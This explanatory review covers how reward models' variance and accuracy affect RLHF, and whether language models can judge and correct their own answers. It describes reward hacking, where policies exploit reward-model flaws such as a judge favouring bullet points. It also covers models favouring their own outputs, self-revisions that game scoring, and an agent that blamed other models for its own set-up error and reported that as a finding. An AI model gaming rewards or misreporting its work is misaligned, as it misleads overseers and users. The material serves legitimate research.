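Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, sampled from the starting policy, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk 1,000-fold on half the prompts. Shrinking a prompt's scores doesn't change their order, so this reward model was perfectly accurate when measured against ArmoRM's rankings.

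| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, unaltered | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to have a variance of one over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and a policy can't learn from that variation because it doesn't choose its prompts.

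The policy's true reward rose significantly more slowly when trained on the shrunken version of ArmoRM than on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a less accurate reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than even training on the unaltered ArmoRM.

The table below shows how closely each property of the reward models correlated with the rise in true reward after one epoch. The last column gives the range over four further analyses with Pythia-1B, which varied the fine-tuning data, the model used to represent true preferences, or how scores were scaled.

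| Property of the reward model | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.26 to 0.41 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.507 | −0.51 to 0.03 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

Variance alone predicted much less for the smaller model. The combined measure was a better predictor than variance in every case, which makes sense because training the policy requires scores that are both well separated and roughly right.

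These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be extreme. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so either could explain why some trained the policy faster than others. The evidence that helps tell these two explanations apart comes mainly from the two versions of ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues say that the negative correlation for accuracy would not hold for every set of reward models.

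Accuracy had clear benefits in the same experiments. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall if training went on long enough. Policies trained with more accurate ones usually reached a given true reward while staying closer to their starting point, which helps to preserve their other abilities.

High variance was not enough to train a good policy either when accuracy was low. In a second set of experiments, the team trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for every policy. Training Pythia-1B with it raised the score from the reward model by 0.47 but the true reward by only 0.11. Training with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the reward model's score less, by 0.32, but the true reward more, by 0.18.

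The best reward model also changed with the policy, as the theory predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the true reward most for a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, although two of the other three reward models scored much higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the true reward least for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

### Can rescaling the scores solve the problem?

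In preliminary runs, Razin and colleagues multiplied all the scores by a large number to spread them further apart, but this did not change the pattern. Multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise that comes from estimating gradients with a few samples. Their optimiser, Adam, adjusts each update for the size of recent gradients, which cancels much of any uniform change of scale. Neither the multiplication nor Adam's adjustment fixes differences between prompts. With the shrunken version of ArmoRM, half the prompts contributed almost nothing to each update.

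GRPO might fix this because it rescales the scores within each prompt's group of responses, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.51 and 0.50 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 1 and 0. Only their order matters, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. A perfectly accurate reward model with tiny differences between its scores could then work very well, but GRPO would also amplify an inaccurate model's mistakes on near-ties.

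The paper's GRPO runs don't test this possibility because they used only the four public reward models, none of which combined perfect accuracy with very low variance. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was again the best, raising the true reward by 0.131. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the same on-policy accuracy but higher variance, raised it by only 0.067. For the fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, all four gave similar results, between 0.274 and 0.290. These runs support the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they provide little evidence on whether low variance still slows training under GRPO. Using GRPO with the shrunken version of ArmoRM would test this directly.

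Rescaling can't help when every response in a group gets the same score. The policy that found no Hamiltonian cycles would have scored zero on every attempt even with a perfect checker, so it would have had nothing to learn from. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would get a correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. The 2026 survey therefore recommends fine-tuning a weak model on examples before reinforcement learning.

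### When a wrong score helps

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm in training and others speed it up.

In the simplest version of their analysis, each response has an adjustable number that sets its probability. Training changes that number at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. A common response can therefore get a stronger push than a rare one with a higher score. Suppose a policy has three possible responses:

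| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| True score | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Initial push from the true scores | 0.016 | 0.284 | −0.300 |
| Initial push if the mediocre response scores −1 | 0.020 | −0.004 | −0.016 |

With the true scores, training pushes toward the mediocre response about 17 times as strongly as toward the excellent one, and the mediocre response soon takes most of the probability. Nearly every sample is then mediocre, so the reward variance is tiny and progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response as low as the bad one, training moves probability directly to the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that training with the true scores can take arbitrarily longer than training with the incorrect ones if the excellent response starts out rare enough.

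A wrong score is usually harmless if it is below the average score of the policy's responses, since training won't raise that response's probability. An error also matters little if the policy almost never generates the response. The harmful errors are high scores for bad responses and middling scores for bad responses that the policy generates often.

The researchers used this to build a looser measure of accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They then used 13 reward models to train each of four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and compared both ordinary accuracy and the new measure with the rise in true reward.

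The new measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. The pattern was similar with GRPO, with other prompts, and when a GPT model judged the trained policies' responses. Knowing which mistakes are harmful in theory has not yet produced a reliable way to choose a reward model.

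The problem with mediocre responses also appears when a program scores the responses. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two requirements in each response, such as starting with a verb. One scoring rule gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter rule could lead it to learn both. But in some cases the model learned both quickly from half points and failed under the stricter rule.

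### Picking the best answer and training a writer

Accuracy is a much better guide to how well a reward model does at best-of-N, which doesn't train the policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

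The team then had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training, wrote all the responses. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

The result was different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as a version of Tulu trained with DPO. For each reward model, the team reported the best policy found at any point in training across various settings. This may have hidden some differences, because a reward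 model that works only briefly can still look good.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies. This happened when the reward model started from a different line of models than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, or when it was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score.

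Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model's scores order the sampled responses. Replacing scores of 0.50 and 0.51 with 0 and 1 doesn't change which response it picks. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N. Policy gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Best-of-N also limits the damage from a reward model's mistakes. It can return a response only if the policy has sampled it, so best-of-16 can make any response at most 16 times as likely. If a reward model gives its highest score to a bad response that the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns that response at most 0.016% of the time.

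Training can increase a response's probability far more. Perfect training would multiply the odds of a response that scores one point above all the others by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Pythia and Tulu experiments both used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which gives a factor of about 485 million. The bad response would then make up 99.98% of the policy's output. Real training also raises the bad response's probability, but by far less.

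Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising but the true quality of its responses stops improving or falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the policy exploits places where the reward model is inaccurate, and that this gets worse as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. An accuracy test measures the reward model's mistakes on a fixed set of responses, but during training the responses shift towards whatever the reward model overrates.

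This also makes it less reassuring that mistakes on rare responses do little harm. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and longer training requires those responses to be rarer at the start. A mistake that has no effect in the first epoch may matter a great deal later.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are prompted judges, language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The trained model's reward rose steadily with both judges. With Qwen3-14B, the model also kept improving on separate tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, but with RRM-32B its results on those tests collapsed.

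The two judges differed in how often they reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold. A judge might correctly choose the first but cite its bullet points as the reason.

To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the judge's reasons matched it.

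| Benchmark | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

During training, the policy receives only a reward based on the judge's verdicts, not its explanations. Bad reasons in those explanations can still matter because they are clues to how the judge will rate new responses. If a judge rates responses higher for having bullet points, it will be right whenever the better response happens to have them. But a policy trained on its verdicts can raise its reward by adding bullet points to everything.

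Lai and colleagues trained policies with different judges. The accuracy of a judge's verdicts correlated only weakly with the average quality of the resulting policies (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of cases in which the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

Those correlations come from only a handful of closely related judges, some of which the team had trained to give better reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference explanations and marked the answers, so the measure may partly reflect how much a judge resembles Gemini. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could have a valid reason that differs from the reference.

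Their training experiment is stronger evidence, because its judges differ mainly in what they were rewarded for. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both its verdict and its reasons were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29.2%.

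The judge trained on reasons then produced a better policy. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 across eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only judge, and 61.7 with the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons. Most of the improvement over the starting model was in conversation. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 67.6 before training and 67.2 afterwards.

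### Benchmarks that predict training results better

A reward model's accuracy can predict training results when the test closely resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can recognise culturally appropriate responses. It covers common knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each in its own language.

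The CARB study used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, then tested the policies on cultural tasks. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while M-RewardBench, a translated version of a general benchmark, accounted for less than 10%. Malik and colleagues had started from the same Tulu model and also used 17 reward models, so CARB probably predicted results better partly because it closely matches the tasks. GRPO might also have helped by making the order of the scores more important, although Shang and colleagues found only weak correlations when they used it. GPT-4o helped write CARB's prompts and rated the policies' open-ended answers, which could have strengthened the link between CARB scores and the policies' results.

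A closer match does not guarantee good predictions. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which response suits a particular user. Human raters found both responses in each pair accurate and relevant, but only the chosen one met that user's needs. The best reward model ranked about 76% of pairs correctly in its strongest category.

The evidence is weak for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts training results. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the policies they produced. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16, while two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The policy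 was also very small, with half a billion parameters.

*RoboReward* (2026) instead measures how far each score is from the correct one, using reward models that watch videos of simulated robots and score their progress on a task. Smaller average errors correlated strongly with better-trained robot policies. Unlike ranking accuracy, average error changes if a reward model's scores move closer together but stay in the same order. Measuring it requires a correct score for every attempt, which a simulator can supply but a preference dataset usually can't. Average error also penalizes every mistake, even though Shang and colleagues found that scoring mediocre responses too low can speed up training.

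## Can a model recognise and correct the faults in its own answers?

A model that judges answers better than it writes them could improve its own answers without further training, either by finding and fixing faults or by writing several drafts and keeping the best. Early tests of this idea, on models from 2023 and 2024, were mostly discouraging.

### Models that wrote better than they chose

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people recruited online, using 13 language datasets that included conversations, summaries and questions about everyday situations. The models and the people wrote answers and also tried to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than the people but was worse at picking the right one. This was true of both models on seven datasets.

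The paradox is a claim about how models compare with people. If $g$ measures how well someone writes and $u$ how well they understand, West and colleagues state it as

$$g(\text{human}) = g(\text{model}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}) - u(\text{model}) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is some reasonably large difference. A person who writes as well as the model should understand much more than it does. A model could fit this description and still pick right answers more often than it writes them, so the result does not establish that judging is harder than writing for the model itself.

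GPT-4's ability to pick the right answer depended heavily on the wrong options. On a summarisation dataset, it picked the right summary every time when the other options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Random guessing would do better than that with five or fewer options. People stayed accurate with both kinds of wrong option.

West and colleagues also asked models about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. The models often made mistakes like this. The researchers assumed that people could answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not test this assumption.

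People wrote the right answers in the multiple-choice language tests, so those tests provide little evidence about whether a model can judge its own answers.

### Choosing among its own drafts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether a model can judge its own answers. They sampled several answers to each question from a model and scored one at random to measure how well the model writes. They then showed the same model all of its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored its choice. If the model could judge its own work, its choices should have scored higher than the random ones.

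They tested 14 models on mathematics word problems (GSM8K), general knowledge (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and test | Random answer | Answer the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, GSM8K | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, TriviaQA | 53.2% | 56.4% |
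| GPT-3.5 Turbo, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TruthfulQA | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.3% |

Only two of the 56 comparisons that Jiang and colleagues count showed a statistically significant gain, both on TriviaQA, for Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Giving the Llama 2 chat models more worked examples, or examples with step-by-step reasoning, made little difference.

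These results are weaker evidence against self-judgement than the count suggests. Choosing among its own answers can help a model only on questions where it has written both right and wrong ones. Suppose this is true of 10% of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, half of the answers to those questions are right, and the model picks a right one 60% of the time. Its accuracy would then rise by one percentage point, and a test of this size would miss a gain that small about half the time. The strongest models in the study did slightly better with their own choices on nearly every task, so they may have had a small but real advantage.

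Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong answers easier to spot. For TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to some other question. For GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The models' choices improved on both tests, and on TriviaQA they became far better than random. The models could follow the instructions and recognise a bad answer, but they had trouble with the ones they had written themselves.

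This helps to explain why other experiments found a clear advantage for judging. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores, they created the wrong scores themselves by altering the right ones, so the model had no particular reason to find them convincing.

The task a model is trained on may also matter. Jiang and colleagues tested two models from the Flan family, whose early training involved filling in gaps in text. Choosing among their own answers raised these models' accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. But the Flan models also learned from different data, so the gap-filling task may not be the cause.

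### Why its own mistakes are hard to see

A model writes a particular wrong answer because it gave that answer a high probability, so its wrong answers are not a random sample of all wrong answers. Whatever made the answer probable during generation can also lead the model to judge it correct when checking it.

Gemma's answers about who makes the Volvo B58 bus, described earlier, show this. When asked to judge its top answer, "BMW", Gemma gave it a 94% chance of being correct, although it was wrong. It gave almost no chance to "Stellantis", another wrong answer, which it would almost never write. Gemma seems to be much better at recognising wrong answers when someone else supplies them than when it produces them itself.

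Mistakes that come from random sampling are easier for a model to catch than those that come from a false belief. Sampling sometimes picks a word or digit that the model gave a low probability. When the model rereads the text, it may give the right version a much higher probability and so detect the mistake.

Suppose a model gets 30 questions wrong, 10 through slips and 20 through false beliefs. If it catches 90% of its slips and 10% of its false beliefs, it finds 11 of the 30 mistakes, or 37%. A second model that is equally good at checking but shares only five of the 20 false beliefs would find more of the first model's mistakes. It would catch 90% of the other 25 and 10% of the five, which comes to 23, or 77%.

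In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in newer models that answer questions about sound recordings. They collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from six open models and labelled each step as right or wrong. About 41% were wrong. They asked 11 models, including the six that had written the reasoning, to find the wrong steps.

The researchers scored each model on how well it told right steps from wrong ones, and compared its score on its own reasoning with its score on the other models' reasoning.

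| Model | Overall score (random guessing scores 37.2) | On its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.1 | Worse |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 43.2 | Better |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 49.7 | Better |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50.5 | Worse |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 62.7 | Much worse |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 63.2 | Much worse |

The two best judges of the six had the most trouble judging their own reasoning. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest of all 11 models, at 67.9, but it wrote none of the reasoning being judged, so its ability to judge its own work remains unknown.

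A natural explanation is that a model makes the same mistakes when checking an answer as when producing it. The most common errors in the benchmark, about a third of the total, were wrong claims about whether a sound or speaker was present. If a model detects a dog that isn't in the recording, it will probably detect the dog again when it checks.

However, Qwen3-Omni could do worse on its own reasoning without being especially bad at spotting its own errors, because better models may make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to find. Comparing its score with those of equally good judges on the same reasoning would test this explanation. The labels could also favour some models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen model proposed them before people reviewed them.

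### Favouring its own work

A model can also rate its own writing too highly without making any particular factual error, which researchers call self-preference. They can measure it by having a model score its own summary and another model's summary of the same article. In an example from *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, GPT-4 gives its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's a 2. Claude 2's share of the total is 2/(2+3), or 0.4, and any share below 0.5 means GPT-4 prefers its own summary.

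That preference might be correct, because GPT-4's summary might be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses studies that controlled for response quality and still found that models favoured their own judgements and those of related models. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a hiring experiment in which models favoured résumés they had written over ones written by people, even when content quality was controlled. The measured bias ranged from 68% to 88% across major commercial and open models.

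Why a model favours its own text is less clear. GPT-4 was better than two weaker models at recognising its own text, so it may favour that text because it recognises it. It may also favour anything that seems familiar, or it may prefer a certain style and therefore write in it. The differences matter for whether a model has something like loyalty to itself, but all three explanations create the same problem for self-correction. The model judges its answers by the same preferences that shaped them, so it will not object to the faults those preferences cause.

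Self-preference is most harmful when the model is wrong. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy. It also reports that when a model's own answer is wrong, its judging suffers more if the model is a stronger one. Altering the text to hide who wrote it made the judges more accurate, although some alterations did not help.

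### How revision can lower accuracy

In the usual form of self-correction, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and revises it in response to the criticism. It may repeat this several times. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes this as inference refinement, which improves a model's answers without changing the model.

Whether it improves them depends on two rates. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first drafts, $s$ the share of right answers that revision spoils, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after revision is

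$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)\,r$$

Revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, which means that

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If revision spoils 10% of the right answers and repairs 15% of the wrong ones, the model loses 7 right answers and gains 4.5. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%, even though it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. To break even, it would have to repair 23.3% of the wrong answers or spoil no more than 6.4% of the right ones.

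The more accurate a model's first answers are, the harder it is to revise them without lowering overall accuracy, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

| Accuracy of first drafts | Accuracy after revision, with the same two rates | Repair rate needed to break even if revision spoils 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 15% |
| 70% | 67.5% | 23.3% |
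| 90% | 82.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 86.3% | Impossible |

More rounds lower accuracy further. If the two rates stay the same, the model that starts at 70% falls to 67.5%, then 65.6%, then 64.2%, and approaches 60%, where it spoils as many answers in each round as it repairs.

A model can lose accuracy in this way even if it is a reasonably good judge, because it can detect errors more often than it can correct them. Suppose it finds fault with 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, so that 74% of its verdicts are correct, and then rewrites every answer it has faulted. If rewriting fixes a wrong answer 25% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time, the model repairs 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, which are the rates used above.

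A model that favours its own answers finds fault with fewer of them, whether they are right or wrong. As a result, it makes fewer right answers worse but also corrects fewer wrong ones. Prompting the model to look for problems has the opposite effect, because it implies that there are problems to find.

### Tests of self-correction

In their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers, find problems, and then improve the answers. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. To improve on 95.5%, a model has to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, so a loss is not very surprising.

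Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could not spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the answer key, which a user would not normally have, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.1%.

Critics of the early studies, whose arguments Jiang and colleagues summarise, also objected to the comparisons. Criticising and revising an answer takes several calls to the model. Using the same number of calls to sample independent answers and take the most common one may work just as well. Other gains may have come from starting with a poor first draft.

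In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues examined studies that had reported successful self-correction. They found that some had used information from the answer key and that others had started with weak prompts. For example, if the first prompt asks for a summary and only the revision prompt asks for fewer than 50 words, the revised summary will score higher because the model has been given a new requirement, not because it has corrected a mistake. Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself with only its own prompted feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

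Jiang and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on self-correction in open-ended writing, an area where it was thought to work, and found that many revisions exploited the scoring. When the task was to write a sentence containing certain words, the model kept extending its previous sentence and often ignored its own feedback, but its score still rose. When asked to make code more readable, it mostly made the variable names longer. Across five tasks, the models preferred their revised version between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, which is close to having no preference.

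### Training a model to correct itself

Training can teach a model to correct its own answers, which prompting did not achieve. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a question, is asked to try again, and gets a reward that depends on whether its answers are correct.

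Rewarding only the final answer would not necessarily teach the model to correct itself, because it could do equally well by writing its best answer the first time and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both attempts together, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

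Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns of the table below convert their results into the rates used above.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The model became somewhat better at correcting wrong answers, but most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. If it had corrected wrong answers at its new rate but still spoiled right ones at its old rate, the second attempt would have scored about 48%, well below the first.

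SCoRe needs the correct answers only during training. The trained model then revises its answers without being told what to change, so this is full self-correction, at least on problems like those it trained on.

### What reasoning models do now

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, usually with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Models now do much of their correcting during that reasoning, before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that during such training its R1-Zero model began to stop and re-examine its earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of doing so.

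Like SCoRe, this training rewards a model for catching and fixing an error, and withholds the reward if the model abandons a right answer. The 2023 results came from prompting models that had little or no training in correcting their own answers, so they are a poor guide to how today's models handle mathematics and code.

Reasoning helps most when a mistake leads to a contradiction. If a model makes an error in algebra, it can substitute its solution into the original equation and see that the two sides differ. But a misremembered fact may not conflict with anything else in the reasoning. More reasoning did not improve GPT 5.4's recall of facts in the tests by Davidson and colleagues. Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, which Zhao and colleagues describe as reasoning-oriented, had the most trouble with their own reasoning in AUDIOPROCESSBENCH.

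Long projects contain many assumptions that nothing forces a model to revisit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It noticed the strange results but attributed them to the models instead of its own set-up, and reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

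*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, but they achieved at most 15% of that technique's gains. Owen and Bye warn that AI will nevertheless claim it can automate such research.

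These failures occurred on difficult, open-ended work, and we can't infer from them how often the models fixed something or made it worse. A model could correct hundreds of small errors in a project and still miss the one that invalidates the result.

### What outside signals change

Models correct themselves most reliably when they are given information that doesn't come from their own judgement. Jiang and colleagues cite several studies in which models improved their answers using tools or feedback based on the correct answer.

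Suppose the model that starts at 70% accuracy is writing programs, and it revises only those that fail a set of tests. Correct tests never fail a working program, so the model spoils none of the working ones. If the tests catch 60% of the faulty programs, the same share that the model found by itself, and the model fixes 25% of those, its accuracy rises to 74.5% instead of falling to 67.5%. The model is no better at finding or fixing faults than before, so the whole difference comes from leaving working programs unchanged.

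Tests that catch every faulty program would raise this to 77.5%. They would also let the model keep trying until a program passes. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, five attempts would bring the accuracy to about 93%. The actual gain would be smaller because real attempts are not independent, and a model that misunderstands a problem will often repeat the misunderstanding.

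Another model can also provide an outside signal, though a less reliable one. Zhao and colleagues had model judges choose between several lines of reasoning about the same recording. Random scoring picked the right answer 47.5% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash picked it 59.4% of the time. Judges that were better at finding wrong steps did not always choose better. Step-Audio-R1 was slightly better than Qwen3-Omni at judging steps, but its choices were right 55.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Qwen3-Omni.

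Each kind of signal detects only some errors. A calculator can show that a product is wrong, but not that the problem called for division instead. A search engine can correct a misremembered date if the model looks it up. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it, but someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question.

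A model that writes its own tests can still miss its mistakes, because the tests can repeat them. Suppose a customer asks for a discount on orders of at least five items, and the model reads this as more than five. It writes a program that gives no discount on exactly five items, then writes a test that checks that five-item orders get no discount, so the faulty program passes.

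## Can a model improve by training on its own verdicts?

Revising an answer leaves the model itself unchanged, so it may make the same mistake the next time someone asks the question. Developers can instead have the model write several answers to each prompt and judge them, then train it on the ones it judged best. They can repeat the process with the trained model. FLORA, described earlier, also trains on a model's verdicts, but it uses some labelled answers as well.

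### Two early systems

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a model's own judgement to train a less harmful model. The first model had been trained only to be helpful and often complied with harmful requests. It answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then used written principles to criticise and rewrite its answers. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

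In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles. The team combined about 183,000 of these verdicts with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm.

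The model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its rewritten answers were still usually less harmful. Larger models did almost as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first. Too much reinforcement learning made the model overly harsh, or led it to tell people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Constitutional AI still relied on people to write the principles and judge helpfulness. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model do all the judging after its initial training. They first trained Llama 2 70B to answer and to judge, using 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO.

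| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any further examples of judging. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, whose judgments determined the win rates, may have favoured them because they were longer. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models. But the model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off with more rounds.

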